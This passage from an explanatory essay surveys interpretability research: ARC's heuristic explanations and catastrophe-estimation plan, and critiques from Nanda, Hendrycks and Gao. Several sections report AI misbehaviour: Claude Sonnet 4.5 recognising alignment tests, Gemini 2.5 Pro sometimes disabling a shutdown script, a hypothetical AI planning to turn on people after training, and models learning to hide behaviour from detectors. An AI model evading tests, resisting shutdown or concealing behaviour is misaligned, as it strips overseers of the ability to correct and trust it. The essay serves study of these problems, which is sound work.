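The case for heuristic explanations depends on surprising behaviour having an explanation that someone could give. ARC bases this view on a proposal by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π, mathematicians would look for the reason and expect to find one, even if they could not turn it into a proof. ARC calls this the no-coincidence principle and applies it to neural networks. A trained network does far better on its training data than a random one would, which would be an outrageous coincidence unless something in its structure accounted for it.

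The principle applies only when coincidences happen much more often than expected by chance. Hilton explains that 10 bits can specify about a thousand possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance of occurring, about ten will occur for no reason.

Gowers's version is too informal to test. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* therefore proposes a mathematical conjecture about reversible circuits, which never turn two different inputs into the same output. For a reversible circuit with $3n$ input bits and $3n$ output bits, the coincidence is that no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output that also ends in $n$ zeros.

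There are $2^{2n}$ inputs of this kind. If the circuit scrambles its input like a random shuffle, each has a chance of about $2^{-n}$ of producing such an output, so the probability that none does is about

$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}}\approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For $n=10$ there are about a million such inputs, and roughly a thousand of them should produce an output ending in ten zeros. The chance that none does is about one in $10^{445}$. Some circuits do have the property, though. A circuit that flips every bit has it, because it turns the final zeros into ones, and the reason is obvious from its design.

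The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has a fairly short explanation that an efficient program could check. The program would have to accept the right explanation for every circuit with the property, and reject every possible explanation for 99% of random circuits. The 99% threshold makes the conjecture much weaker than it looks. Raising it to 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, a claim about the limits of short proofs that most complexity theorists think is false.

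The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suspects that its conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. If the conjecture is false, ARC might lose faith that neural networks can be explained and look for another research direction. But even if it's true, it would show only that explanations exist, not that anyone can find them for a large trained model, which is a harder question.

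### The matching sampling principle

Until 2025 ARC had no benchmark for deciding whether its estimates were good enough. It now compares them with sampling.

Suppose we want the average output of a network $M_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, over random inputs $x$. (The inputs can be random bits even if we care about realistic text or pictures, because we can count a generative model that turns the bits into such data as part of the network.) If we run the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times and average the results, the expected squared error is the variance of a single output divided by the number of runs, which is $\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}[M_\theta(x)]$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this takes 10,000 runs.

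ARC's first version of the matching sampling principle holds a mechanistic estimator to that standard. For every network architecture there should be an estimator $G$, and for every setting of the weights there should be an explanation $\pi$, also called advice, whose length is at most proportional to the number of weights. Given the weights, the advice and any $\varepsilon > 0$, the estimator should meet three conditions:

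- It takes no more time than $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, up to a constant factor.
- Its squared error is at most $\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}[M_\theta(x)]$.
- It is mechanistic.

ARC uses an example to show why deduction might keep up with sampling, which works on any network without anyone understanding it. A circuit takes 100 input bits and outputs 0 or 1. Mean propagation estimates an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. With $2^{100}$ possible inputs, a gap of that size can't be luck, so the circuit must have some structure that mean propagation leaves out.

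Some gates may share inputs, as in the circuit with three bits. The advice can record this, and the estimator can then correct its answer without running the circuit. Alternatively, only the first 10 bits may affect the output. Then only 1,024 cases matter, and 49% heads is not unusual in 1,024 coin tosses. The advice records that the other 90 bits have no effect, and the estimator runs the 1,024 cases to get the exact answer.

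If there is time for only 512 runs, the estimator can check half the cases and assume that the others split evenly. Its typical error is then about half that of a sampler with the same number of runs. When the remaining facts about a circuit are patternless, little can be done except run it, so the principle is only that an estimator can match sampling. ARC hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do far better on trained networks, because they have so much structure to exploit.

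A lot depends on that hope, because matching sampling would be useless for rare catastrophes. Suppose the output is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, and the true probability is $10^{-18}$. The variance is then also about $10^{-18}$. With a budget of a million runs, the principle allows an error of up to

$$10^{-3}\times\sqrt{10^{-18}}=10^{-12},$$

which is a million times the probability itself. An estimator that returned zero would pass. The principle is therefore a minimum standard for the theory, and a useful estimator would have to exceed it by a wide margin.

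#### Stopping the advice from giving the answer

ARC itself points out a flaw in the first version. The advice could simply contain the average output, and the estimator could then meet the accuracy standard by copying that number, without using any structure.

ARC's repair is to ask many questions and choose among them at random. The network now takes two inputs, a context $c$ and the usual $x$, and the estimator has to give the average output for a randomly chosen context. The context might be the opening of a conversation, for example, with $x$ standing for everything random that follows. The standard becomes

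$$\mathbb{E}_c\!\left[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\right]\;\le\;\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\!\left[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right].$$

A context of 100 bits allows about $10^{30}$ different questions, so advice the size of the network is far too small to list every answer. It has to contain something that helps with all of the questions, and a description of the network's structure is the natural candidate.

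ARC endorses this version of the principle, which holds only on average over contexts. ARC can't require accuracy for every context, because a context could encode an arbitrary program, and the advice must be fixed before the context is chosen, so it could contain nothing about that program.

#### Explaining a network while training it

Knowing that an explanation exists doesn't help much if nobody can find it. ARC therefore has another version of the principle, called "train and explain". A training algorithm starts from a random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the training data, and produces a network. For every such algorithm, there should be an explaining algorithm that starts from the same seed, takes at most a constant multiple of the training time, and produces the advice. The estimator then has to match sampling on average over seeds as well as contexts.

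ARC imagines the training and explanation algorithms running side by side, with the explanation growing as the network learns structure. If explaining takes as long as training, the total computation doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

Cryptography offers another reason to watch the training instead of studying the finished network. According to Winer, most cryptographers believe that anyone could scramble a program so thoroughly that no feasible analysis of the code would reveal more than running it does. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, nobody could hope to explain them afterwards, but an observer who watched the structure form would not have to unscramble anything.

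But the estimator then has to rely on the explaining algorithm's advice without being able to check it. Suppose a training algorithm tries many random networks and keeps the one with the strangest average output. That network is strange only because the training algorithm selected it, and its weights contain no compact evidence of this. The explaining algorithm observes the selection, but it can only state the result in its advice. ARC accepts uncheckable advice because the guarantee in this version comes from showing that the explaining algorithm works on average. Requiring checkable advice would multiply the estimator's running time by about the number of weights, which ARC does not expect to be feasible.

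ARC's method has a real disadvantage compared with compact proofs, because people would have to trust the procedure that produced the advice. Anyone can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it, which was one of Gross's reasons for wanting AI systems to write proofs.

### Counting what remains unexplained

Compact proofs grade an explanation on two scales, length and tightness. ARC's surprise accounting uses a single scale, measured in bits. One bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing the way someone called it. The total is

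$$\text{surprise of the explanation}+\text{surprise of the behaviour, given the explanation}.$$

An explanation is better when the sum of two quantities is lower. The first is the surprise of the explanation, which is the number of things that had to work out for no apparent reason for it to be true. The second is the surprise of the behaviour, which is how unlikely the behaviour would be by chance even if the explanation is right.

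ARC demonstrates this on a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Its 8 input bits feed both a top half and a bottom half, and a final gate joins the two. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, each output is like a coin toss and adds 1 bit, for a total of 256 bits.

Someone may then notice that the final gate is an OR, which is true three quarters of the time on random inputs, so each TRUE output is less surprising. Specifying that the gate is an OR rather than an AND takes 1 bit, and the remaining surprise is $256\times\log_2(4/3)\approx106$ bits.

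The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern that makes the halves tend to disagree. Recording that pattern takes another 15 bits and saves almost exactly as many, so the total barely changes. Recording it becomes worthwhile once we also notice that every AND in the top half has an OR in the matching place in the bottom half, and vice versa. The two halves therefore always give opposite outputs, so the OR gate that combines them always outputs TRUE, and nothing about the behaviour remains surprising.

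| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

To judge whether 23 bits is the best possible total, ARC compares it with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. Here the 23 bits correspond to 23 choices between two options, and random choices would produce this pattern in about one in eight million circuits. ARC built the bottom half of the circuit by copying and negating a random top half, which fixes exactly those choices. When the surprise matches the optimisation, there is no reason to expect a better explanation, and ARC counts the behaviour as fully understood.

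Full understanding in this sense can be dull. If a network has memorised a list of facts, the list is a good enough explanation unless some pattern in the facts gives a lower total. Full understanding also doesn't require a proof. The last explanation in the table is one, but for a circuit that computes a cryptographic hash, the best explanation might treat the outputs as random.

The accounting is straightforward here because everyone can see the gates and agree on what an alternative would have been. For a trained network, researchers would first have to choose a formal language for explanations, and that choice would affect how many bits an explanation takes. They would also have to measure how much optimisation the training applied. In 2024 ARC planned to write an explanation with adjustable parts and tune them during training to minimise the total surprise, but ARC left many of the details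 unspecified.

An explanation's score doesn't depend on whether people can read it, which suits ARC because it wants an algorithm to read it. ARC thinks it is unsafe to assume that people can understand the structures that matter for safety. It also refuses to rely on convenient assumptions about how networks store information, such as the common one that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. The drawback is that nobody could check such an explanation by reading it. People could test the estimator where sampling also works, but for catastrophes too rare to sample, they would have only its estimate.

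### From an explanation to a safer model

ARC's plan for using all this has four steps:

1. Watch the model during training to detect structure as it forms.
2. Turn that structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator.
3. Use the estimator, along with a description of the inputs the model will meet, to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.
4. Train the model to bring that estimate down.

The third step needs a definition of catastrophe. ARC suggests using a catastrophe detector, such as a team of AI models that carefully investigates each output and marks it as catastrophic or not. During training, one process then searches for the kinds of input on which the estimated probability of catastrophe is highest, and an opposing process adjusts the model to lower that probability.

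Developers can already use sampling to find failures and train against them, but rare failures may not turn up in the samples, and some failures can't be sampled at all. ARC imagines a model that becomes dangerous when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. No tester could write that input, but the model might one day recognise it. An estimator that used the model's structure could account for the model's response to the factors without knowing them.

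Under the matching sampling principle, estimates should be accurate for contexts chosen at random. But a search for the most dangerous inputs is not random, and it may favour inputs where the estimate is wrong. Winer therefore says that the plan needs an estimator that is robust against adversaries, which the principle does not provide.

#### The undeveloped steps

Winer acknowledges that much of the plan is missing. The estimators are the most advanced part, at least for random networks. He calls ARC's ideas for identifying structure and turning it into advice half-baked, and says ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. He thinks good toy examples would be a big win and continued failure would be a serious warning sign.

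ARC's best guess is that advice should take the form of compression. Winer's example is AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without any training data. A short program containing only the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed could in principle reproduce the whole network, but it would take as long to run as the original training. Perhaps the right advice is a series of programs, each longer and faster to run than the last.

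Real inputs raise a different problem, because only data can show how often people ask a chatbot for homework help or relationship advice. Winer thinks learning this from data is compatible with ARC's distrust of samples. His reason is that training has shaped the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them. Unless someone deliberately tampers with the data, nothing has shaped people's questions to do the same. ARC has spent little time on the details, though Winer thinks they are now well-defined technical problems.

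Winer says the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align a model *to*. The plan needs a mathematical function that scores outcomes, and no one has a good one. ARC may try to base the function on what users would approve of after learning more, while making sure that the AI can't raise its score by manipulating them.

The least developed part is mechanistic anomaly detection, which ARC would use against a model capable enough to fool the catastrophe detector. ARC would explain why the detector normally finds nothing wrong, then flag any case where it finds nothing wrong for a different reason. The model would be trained to avoid both these flags and detected catastrophes.

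Mark Xu, who co-wrote the 2022 paper with Christiano, discussed an example with Filan in 2023. An AI checks the date every day and plans to turn against people on day 50, but its developers train it only up to day 40. Any accurate explanation of its good behaviour during training must include the fact that the check always found a date before day 50. On day 50 that stops being true, so the usual explanation no longer applies, and the monitoring system raises an alarm before anyone knows what the AI will do next.

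But a harmless AI can also meet a date it has never seen, and Xu accepts that flagging every new value would produce too many alarms. He hopes to distinguish new situations that the AI handles with its usual reasoning from those where it switches to another kind. For example, a model that has learned to add should not set off an alarm just because the numbers are larger than before. Filan objected that if "the same reasoning" is broad enough to cover a military command dealing with its first coup, it may also be broad enough to cover an AI that has always been waiting for its chance. Xu called the objection "extremely valid".

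Three years later, Winer writes that nobody has managed to turn the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that he can't begin to say how it would work. Some of his colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC has mostly put it aside while it works on explaining why models perform well. Winer lists it as optional in the plan, but without it, a model that fooled the catastrophe detector would receive a low estimate, however accurate the estimator was, and training against that estimate would reward the deception.

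## The case that full understanding of frontier models is out of reach

ARC's plan needs an algorithm that can find a complete explanation of a large trained model. Neel Nanda once hoped that people could find such an explanation. By studying the weights of a small network trained on clock arithmetic, he discovered that it had learned an algorithm based on trigonometry, which he had not expected. He told 80,000 Hours in an interview that results like this made him think researchers might come to understand everything important inside a model.

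He still thinks it was right to find out how far that could go, but says the ambitious vision hasn't worked out very well. He used to think interpretability had a low chance of being "an incredibly big deal", and now thinks it has a high chance of being a moderately big one.

### A standard that no method meets

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote of the "tantalizing possibility" that researchers could understand the inner workings of AI systems before those systems become overwhelmingly powerful. The next month, Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, responded to an argument he often met in discussions of AI safety. The argument is that a deceptive AI can tell people whatever they want to hear but should find its internal computation much harder to fake, so people have to look inside an AI to be sure it is honest.

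Nanda used to believe this, and he agrees that tests of outward behaviour have deep flaws. But he objects that people who make the argument hold those tests to a strict standard that they don't apply to interpretability. By high reliability he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he doubts that any current line of research will achieve that for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In the interview he compares achieving it to guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray you.

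He is less sure of this than the title suggests. He calls it a very strong claim about the future of research and limits it to research done by humans. He says he can't reason well about what would happen if AI systems did the equivalent of thousands of years of interpretability research in a data centre. This exception matters a lot for proof-grade work, because Gross wants AI systems to write proofs and ARC wants an algorithm to produce its explanations.

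### Why the explanations stay incomplete

Models do many things in parallel. When someone asks a language model which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model looks up a fact about him, but Nanda expects that it also follows a number of cruder rules. The word "Jordan" makes basketball a little more likely as an answer, whatever the first name is. Basketball also becomes more likely because it is a common sport, and less likely because football may be more popular. Other rules keep the answer in English. A complete explanation would have to include all of these rules, even for a question this simple. Nanda compares that level of detail to knowing a man well enough to say that he is talking 1% faster than usual because he slept half an hour less.

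Nanda's team at DeepMind sees this as the general pattern. In its view, networks have some legible structure that explains the main features of their behavior, plus a long tail of increasingly messy heuristics that also affect performance. The team thinks interpretability has succeeded by concentrating on the legible structure, and that nobody has made much progress on the tail. Nanda guesses that important capabilities, including deception, belong to the legible structure, but he says he can't be sure.

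If he is right, partial understanding could catch a good deal of deception, but it wouldn't give a proof, because a prover has to bound the tail as well. The tail may also be harder for ARC to handle than structureless noise. ARC can hope to treat noise as random, but a messy rule of thumb is structure with real effects, so ARC's advice would have to record it.

A second difficulty is **superposition**. A model may have to represent millions of concepts with a list of about 10,000 activations, so it compresses the concepts into overlapping patterns. Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo this compression by rewriting activations as combinations of features. They resemble the crosscoders that Gross was studying, but usually work on one layer at a time. The rewriting is never exact, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the error as significant, with "no signs of going away".

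When researchers enlarge the dictionary, it picks up concepts that were previously part of the error. The error therefore contains things that the model represents, not just interference between overlapping patterns. Anyone who made a heuristic estimate by assuming the error was patternless would have been wrong about at least part of it.

Even a good experiment's result can have several explanations. Nanda's example in the interview is a well-known paper from David Bau's research group, which edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model would even give directions to the tower by way of Rome, as if its belief had really changed. The edit could have produced this result by replacing the old record or by adding a new one strong enough to override it. Later work suggested that it had added a new one, because if someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked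 where Barack Obama was born, the edited model would answer Rome. The distinction matters for safety because dangerous knowledge that a developer has only overridden is much easier to recover than knowledge the developer has removed.

#### When other parts compensate

Self-repair undermines tests that switch off part of a network, because other parts may change what they do in response. Suppose part A adds 3 points to the score of the right answer, while part B adds nothing as long as A is working. If a researcher switches A off and B starts adding 2 points, the score falls by only 1, so A's contribution looks like 1 point instead of 3.

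Some attention heads, called negative heads, cause a similar problem. They lower the score of whichever answer the other heads promote. If a researcher switches off a head that promotes the right answer, the negative heads lower that answer's score by less, so the score partly recovers.

DeepMind's team doubts that near-complete reverse-engineering is within reach, partly because self-repair prevents researchers from getting clean information by switching parts off. Self-repair is a less direct objection to proofs and mechanistic estimates. Researchers who calculate a bound from the weights don't have to switch anything off, so they can't be misled in this way. But they do have to account for every backup, including those that do nothing on ordinary inputs, and they would normally have worked out the mechanism by switching parts off.

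The team also points out that the object of study has become more complicated, because people increasingly care about what a model does over a long conversation or while using software tools. The model picks each word partly at random and then reads it back as input, so an explanation of how it produces one word covers only a tiny part of the behaviour.

#### What the unexplained part could hide

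Even a nearly complete explanation of a model may not be enough to rule out deception. In the interview, Nanda agreed with Wiblin that if researchers understand 90% of a model, the deception could be in the other 10%, and if they understand 99%, it could be in the last 1%. Counting weights is a crude way to measure understanding, but it gives a sense of scale. In a model with a trillion weights, an unexplained 0.1% is a billion weights, more than eight times as many as OpenAI's first GPT model had.

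So interpretability can provide good evidence that a model *is* deceptive, but a search that finds nothing tells us little.

A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* suggested that if you really understand 99.9% of a model, you can run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception in it. Another commenter agreed in principle, but said that no explanation so far accounts for more than about 20–50% of the tiny parts of a model that it tries to explain. A sceptic in an earlier discussion, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, also says that existing work fails to explain much of models' performance.

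A further reply was that it is unclear in what sense anyone "understands" a model that runs on an autoencoder's version of its activations. The exact sizes of the features can carry information that nobody has explained, and some features may not mean quite what their labels suggest. Nobody can tell what might emerge from a very large number of rules, even if each one makes sense separately.

A prover has to assume the worst about any part of the model that remains unexplained. If that part is large, the proved guarantee is still true but weak, perhaps too weak to be useful. Staying true despite gaps is an advantage over partial interpretability, in which a researcher can miss something and never know. But it doesn't make the unexplained part any smaller, and the sceptics and Gross have much the same expectations about how large that part will be in frontier models.

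### A year of sparse autoencoders

DeepMind's team reached its view partly through disappointing experience. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which it hoped would make any set of activations readable. For the first half of the year, it measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reproduce activations using only a few features at a time. The scores improved, and applying the technique to frontier models caused no failures. But the team says it learned little about whether its original hope was realistic, because a perfect score, which would have been a great result, was very unlikely, and nobody knew what a better but imperfect score meant.

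The team learned much more when it tested the autoencoders on practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would hold up better on unfamiliar data than a linear probe, the obvious alternative. A linear probe is a simple statistical formula that researchers fit to a model's activations to detect a given concept. The prediction was mostly wrong. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from models.

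Sparse autoencoders did well at finding things that nobody was looking for. In one experiment that Nanda admires, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged several teams to discover it. A team that had a sparse autoencoder won, and its New York member finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work. The experiment was easier than the real problem in one respect, because the teams had a dataset that included the suspicious documents used to train the goal, though these were only a small fraction of it.

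Nanda divides the results in the same way in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025. He calls autoencoders "pretty great" for suggesting what might be going on in a system, but says simpler methods beat them when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. The team gave the technique lower priority because it didn't seem useful enough to justify how much the field was investing in it.

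This is fair evidence against one way of taking networks apart, but weaker evidence against proof-grade work. Nobody was trying to turn the autoencoders into a bound or an estimate, and ARC refuses to assume that models store concepts in the way autoencoders require. The lesson about measurement is more relevant here. Researchers could improve a reconstruction score for months without knowing what the score was useful for, whereas a proved accuracy, or a prediction that beats sampling, has a definite meaning from the start.

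### Partial understanding that worked

The team's favourite counter-example to ambitious interpretability is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the measured rate of misalignment was 0% because the model had become so good at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic dealt with this in a very simple way:

1. They recorded the model's activations on a pair of contrasting prompts, one suggesting that it was in a test and the other that it was talking to a real user.
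2. They subtracted one list of activations from the other, which left a steering vector, a rough direction for "this is a test".
3. They subtracted that vector from the model's activations while it took the alignment tests again.

The measured rate rose to about 8%. Nobody had to know how the model recognises tests or how that recognition leads it to behave better. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this single pair of prompts, even though researchers had worked on them for years, partly to find cleaner directions.

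The 8% figure isn't a reliable measure of how the model behaves when it is sure nobody is testing it, because the steering vector only partly suppressed the model's recognition that it was being tested. The vector might also partly represent misalignment itself, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the bad behaviour it seemed to reveal. DeepMind's team doesn't believe that happened here, but says researchers should check for it.

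The researchers improved the test by correcting one difference they had noticed between it and real use, then sampled as before. The correction was valuable because it showed Anthropic that a reassuring result was misleading. But it gives no protection against differences nobody has noticed, or against failures too rare to turn up in the tests, which are the cases that researchers pursuing proof-grade interpretability worry about most.

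Sometimes the team didn't need a model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and had been told that it would be shut down before it could finish them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When the researchers stated clearly that shutdown took precedence over everything else, Gemini always complied. The research group Palisade later reported that the same clarification didn't always work on some of OpenAI's Codex models.

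*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concludes from cases like these that ambitious reverse-engineering is one bet among several, that interpretability can be useful without it, and that an additional researcher is more likely to make a difference by working on concrete tasks with modern models. People sometimes attribute a broader conclusion to the paper, but the team doesn't say that reverse-engineering is useless or should stop, and it can't rule out that the work would succeed with more time and investment. Members of the team disagree about how much curiosity-driven basic science the field should have.

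More controversially, the team wants researchers to justify ambitious work by what it makes possible on such tasks. ARC partly does this already by trying to predict a network's average output more accurately than sampling does with the same amount of computing. That task has a clear result, and a method can fail at it. But the team holds work on toy models to a higher standard, because the quirks of a tiny network may not carry over to large ones. So ARC would still have to show that success on random networks brings it closer to a safe frontier model.

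### Hendrycks and complex systems

Nanda was disappointed by how the research turned out, but Dan Hendrycks thinks it was a mistake to expect a different result. In AI Frontiers, he argues that AI models, like weather systems, living things and minds, have huge numbers of parts joined by many weak connections. Such systems have properties that nobody would find by studying the parts. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and psychologists rarely explain what someone did by adding up the contributions of the person's neurons.

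His strongest argument is that an advanced model is too large to compress into an explanation a person could hold in mind. The model's weights take up terabytes, while the explanation would have to fit in about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is a billion times smaller. If a paragraph could capture how the model behaves, it should be possible to build a vastly smaller model that does the same job, and nobody would have needed the large one. He quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who argued similarly in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian in a picture, someone would have solved that problem long ago.

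Researchers can still summarise a model by keeping only its main features, but Hendrycks says this loses the unusual cases, which are often where the danger is.

This is a strong argument against a short explanation of *everything* a model does, but a weaker one against a short explanation of a single property. ARC's circuit of logic gates looks random, but 23 bits are enough to explain why it always outputs TRUE, and the explanation doesn't have to summarise what each gate contributes on each input. A large model might likewise have a fairly simple reason for never doing some particular thing. Nobody knows whether trained models have such reasons for the properties that matter, and the size of the weights doesn't settle the question.

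Hendrycks also thinks that the field's record is poor. He gives several examples:

- Saliency maps are supposed to highlight the parts of an input that influenced a model's decision. In 2020 researchers found that the maps barely changed when they set some of the model's layers to random values.
- In 2021 researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to a clear type of sentence. On a different dataset the pattern vanished.
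- In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, that handled one specific task. Those parts did worse when the team slightly changed the format of the questions.

He concludes that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and that people should plan as if the approach will fail, though he doesn't ask researchers to abandon it entirely. That judgement is too harsh if the hidden-goal experiment counts as a return. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford reply to sceptics, lists other benefits, such as better language model designs that came from discovering induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. These benefits are mostly improvements in how well models work, so they show that the research has had some returns but do little to show returns for safety.

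The examples from BERT and Chinchilla also support grading explanations by proof. In both cases an explanation seemed right until someone tested it on new inputs, and Gross proposed proof-based grading to prevent this kind of mistake.

Hendrycks prefers a top-down approach called representation engineering, which involves looking for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthening or weakening those patterns. He helped develop the method, and he and his colleagues have used it to make models more honest and harder to attack. The successful steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a similar intervention and supports his case. He also notes that models often keep most of their behaviour when entire layers are removed, which suggests to him that single components matter less than the model's overall organisation.

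Forecasters know a lot about typical weather because they have seen so much of it, and people can learn about a model's typical behaviour in the same way. But the top-down approach would provide less assurance than full understanding about very unfamiliar inputs, because a pattern that researchers found on familiar ones might not mean the same thing there.

### Gao's defence

Leo Gao published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* in the same month as the DeepMind team's post. He gives two reasons to want full understanding even when partial methods produce useful results sooner.

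The first analogy comes from programming. A programmer can look for a bug by adding lines that print what the program is doing at various points, but each attempt reveals only a little, and the resulting picture can be misleading. A debugger lets the programmer stop the program and inspect everything, which often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks that understanding a model's mechanism would similarly help with questions that are hard to settle from behaviour, such as whether the model is scheming against its developers.

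His second reason is that future AI systems will probably be very different from current ones. Someone who understands why a safety technique works has a better chance of adapting it to a new system, or at least of seeing that it's about to fail. For example, the steering vector for Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on that model, but without knowing how the model recognises tests, researchers can only try the method on the next model to see whether it works.

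A commenter on the post added a third reason. If developers use a partial method to detect bad behaviour and then train against what it detects, they may teach the model to hide the behaviour from that method. A fuller understanding might show what causes the behaviour, so that developers can correct the cause.

DeepMind's team thinks ambitious work lacks good feedback, but Gao says it has plenty. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with those their explanation predicts and check whether the model still performs as well, or they can apply causal scrubbing to a circuit. On the strictest such tests that he and others can devise, every existing technique scores "precisely zero".

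Gao takes this as good news about the tests, because it leaves so much room for improvement. Researchers have to use weaker tests for now, and progress means meeting stricter and stricter ones. He admits that this creates a bad incentive, because a paper that meets a stricter test may report a result that looks no more impressive than older ones. He therefore wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

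A sceptic can draw the opposite conclusion from the same zeros. If a decade of research scores zero on the tests that matter, the goal may be unattainable, and a zero doesn't show how far away the goal is. Gross's measure is more informative because the guarantee from a proof can be 28%, 70% or 95%, but it has given those figures only for tiny networks.

Gao's best evidence of progress is a comparison between two circuits. In 2022 researchers explained how a small language model performs a simple task using more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and didn't try to explain the MLP layers. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because his team gets these small circuits by training new models in which most connections are absent. DeepMind's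 team sees no sign that models built to be interpretable will become cheap enough to use at the frontier.

Gao doesn't expect the method to scale directly either. He hopes to produce a fully understood equivalent of GPT-1 and use what he learns to produce an equivalent of GPT-2. He concedes that complete understanding might be impossible, but thinks the payoff would be large enough to justify trying.

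### Explanations that no person could hold

The most probing objection to Gao came from a commenter who asked what full understanding would consist of. If it means that some person could answer any question about the model, the commenter considers it unattainable, because the world is very detailed, an AI inherits much of that detail, and no human can hold it all in mind.

Perhaps the person could instead look up the relevant details for each question, given enough time. But to be certain of an answer, they would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it, which would again require accounting for all the detail. Any short explanation of a single property has this problem, including the kind that seemed to avoid Hendrycks's argument about size.

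The last possibility is that the person gives up on certainty and relies on good heuristic arguments. The commenter used to be more hopeful about this, but says self-repair and negative heads make it hard in practice. The commenter also sees no clear reason to call such work ambitious rather than pragmatic. The commenter still wants ambitious research to continue as part of a wider portfolio, and thinks many of its methods are more likely than others to carry over to future systems.

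The first two steps don't apply to ARC's plan, because an algorithm would read the explanation, so nobody would have to remember it or compress terabytes into a paragraph. The third step applies in part. ARC's advice could in principle include a backup component, like any other structure, but only if the algorithm that produces the advice can detect a component that has had no visible effect so far.

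Hendrycks's point about unusual cases also partly applies to ARC's approach. An explanation as large as the model could cover those cases, but the estimator can match sampling on average without getting them right.

Compact proofs are more vulnerable to the commenter's objection if people are supposed to read them. Even a compact proof about a frontier model could be far longer than a person could read in a lifetime. A computer could check it, and the guarantee would hold even if no human understood the argument. But existing proofs began with people working out how a tiny network operates, and much of their appeal is that they test and improve what people know. The objection applies in full to using proofs this way on a frontier model. If AI systems wrote the proofs instead, human memory would no longer be the limit, but people might learn little from them, as Filan feared.

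## What has been explained so far, from ten-parameter networks to wide random ones

Nanda and Hendrycks doubt that anyone can completely explain a model with billions of weights. The largest trained network that ARC has completely explained so far has about 32 weights (ARC calls them parameters). ARC does much better with untrained networks, whose weights are random. For some of these with more than 300,000 weights, it can predict the average output more accurately than sampling does with the same amount of computation.

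### A network with ten weights

In January 2026 ARC released AlgZoo, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights that it had trained on simple tasks. ARC thinks ambitious researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding huge models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones. Language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so ARC thinks anyone who hopes to fully explain a language model should be able to explain these networks first.

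ARC tries to estimate each network's performance mechanistically. Under its surprise accounting, full understanding requires the total surprise to be as low as the amount of optimisation that went into the network, but ARC usually aims for the easier goal of matching random sampling.

ARC has spent by far the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These recurrent networks read one number at a time and update a short list of activations after each. Every update ends with ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ARC draws the input numbers from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

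The simplest of these networks reads only two numbers, so the second-largest is just the smaller one. It has two neurons and ten weights, and it gets about one sequence in 13,000 wrong. ARC begins by rescaling the neurons, which leaves the outputs unchanged but turns the two input weights into +1 and −1. Suppose the first number, $x_0$, is positive. After the network has also read the second number, $x_1$, its neurons hold

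$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-p\,x_0)\quad\text{and}\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(q\,x_0-x_1),$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the sizes of two weights. Training has made $p$ at most 1 and $q$ at least 1. The output weights combine the neurons into a score, $\Delta = D\,h_2 - A\,h_1$, where $A$ and $D$ are positive. The network picks the second number as the smaller one if $\Delta$ is positive, and the first if it is negative. There are three cases:

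- If $x_1$ is greater than $q\,x_0$, only $h_1$ is above zero, so $\Delta$ is negative and the network correctly picks the first number.
- If $x_1$ is less than $p\,x_0$, only $h_2$ is above zero, so $\Delta$ is positive and the network correctly picks the second number.
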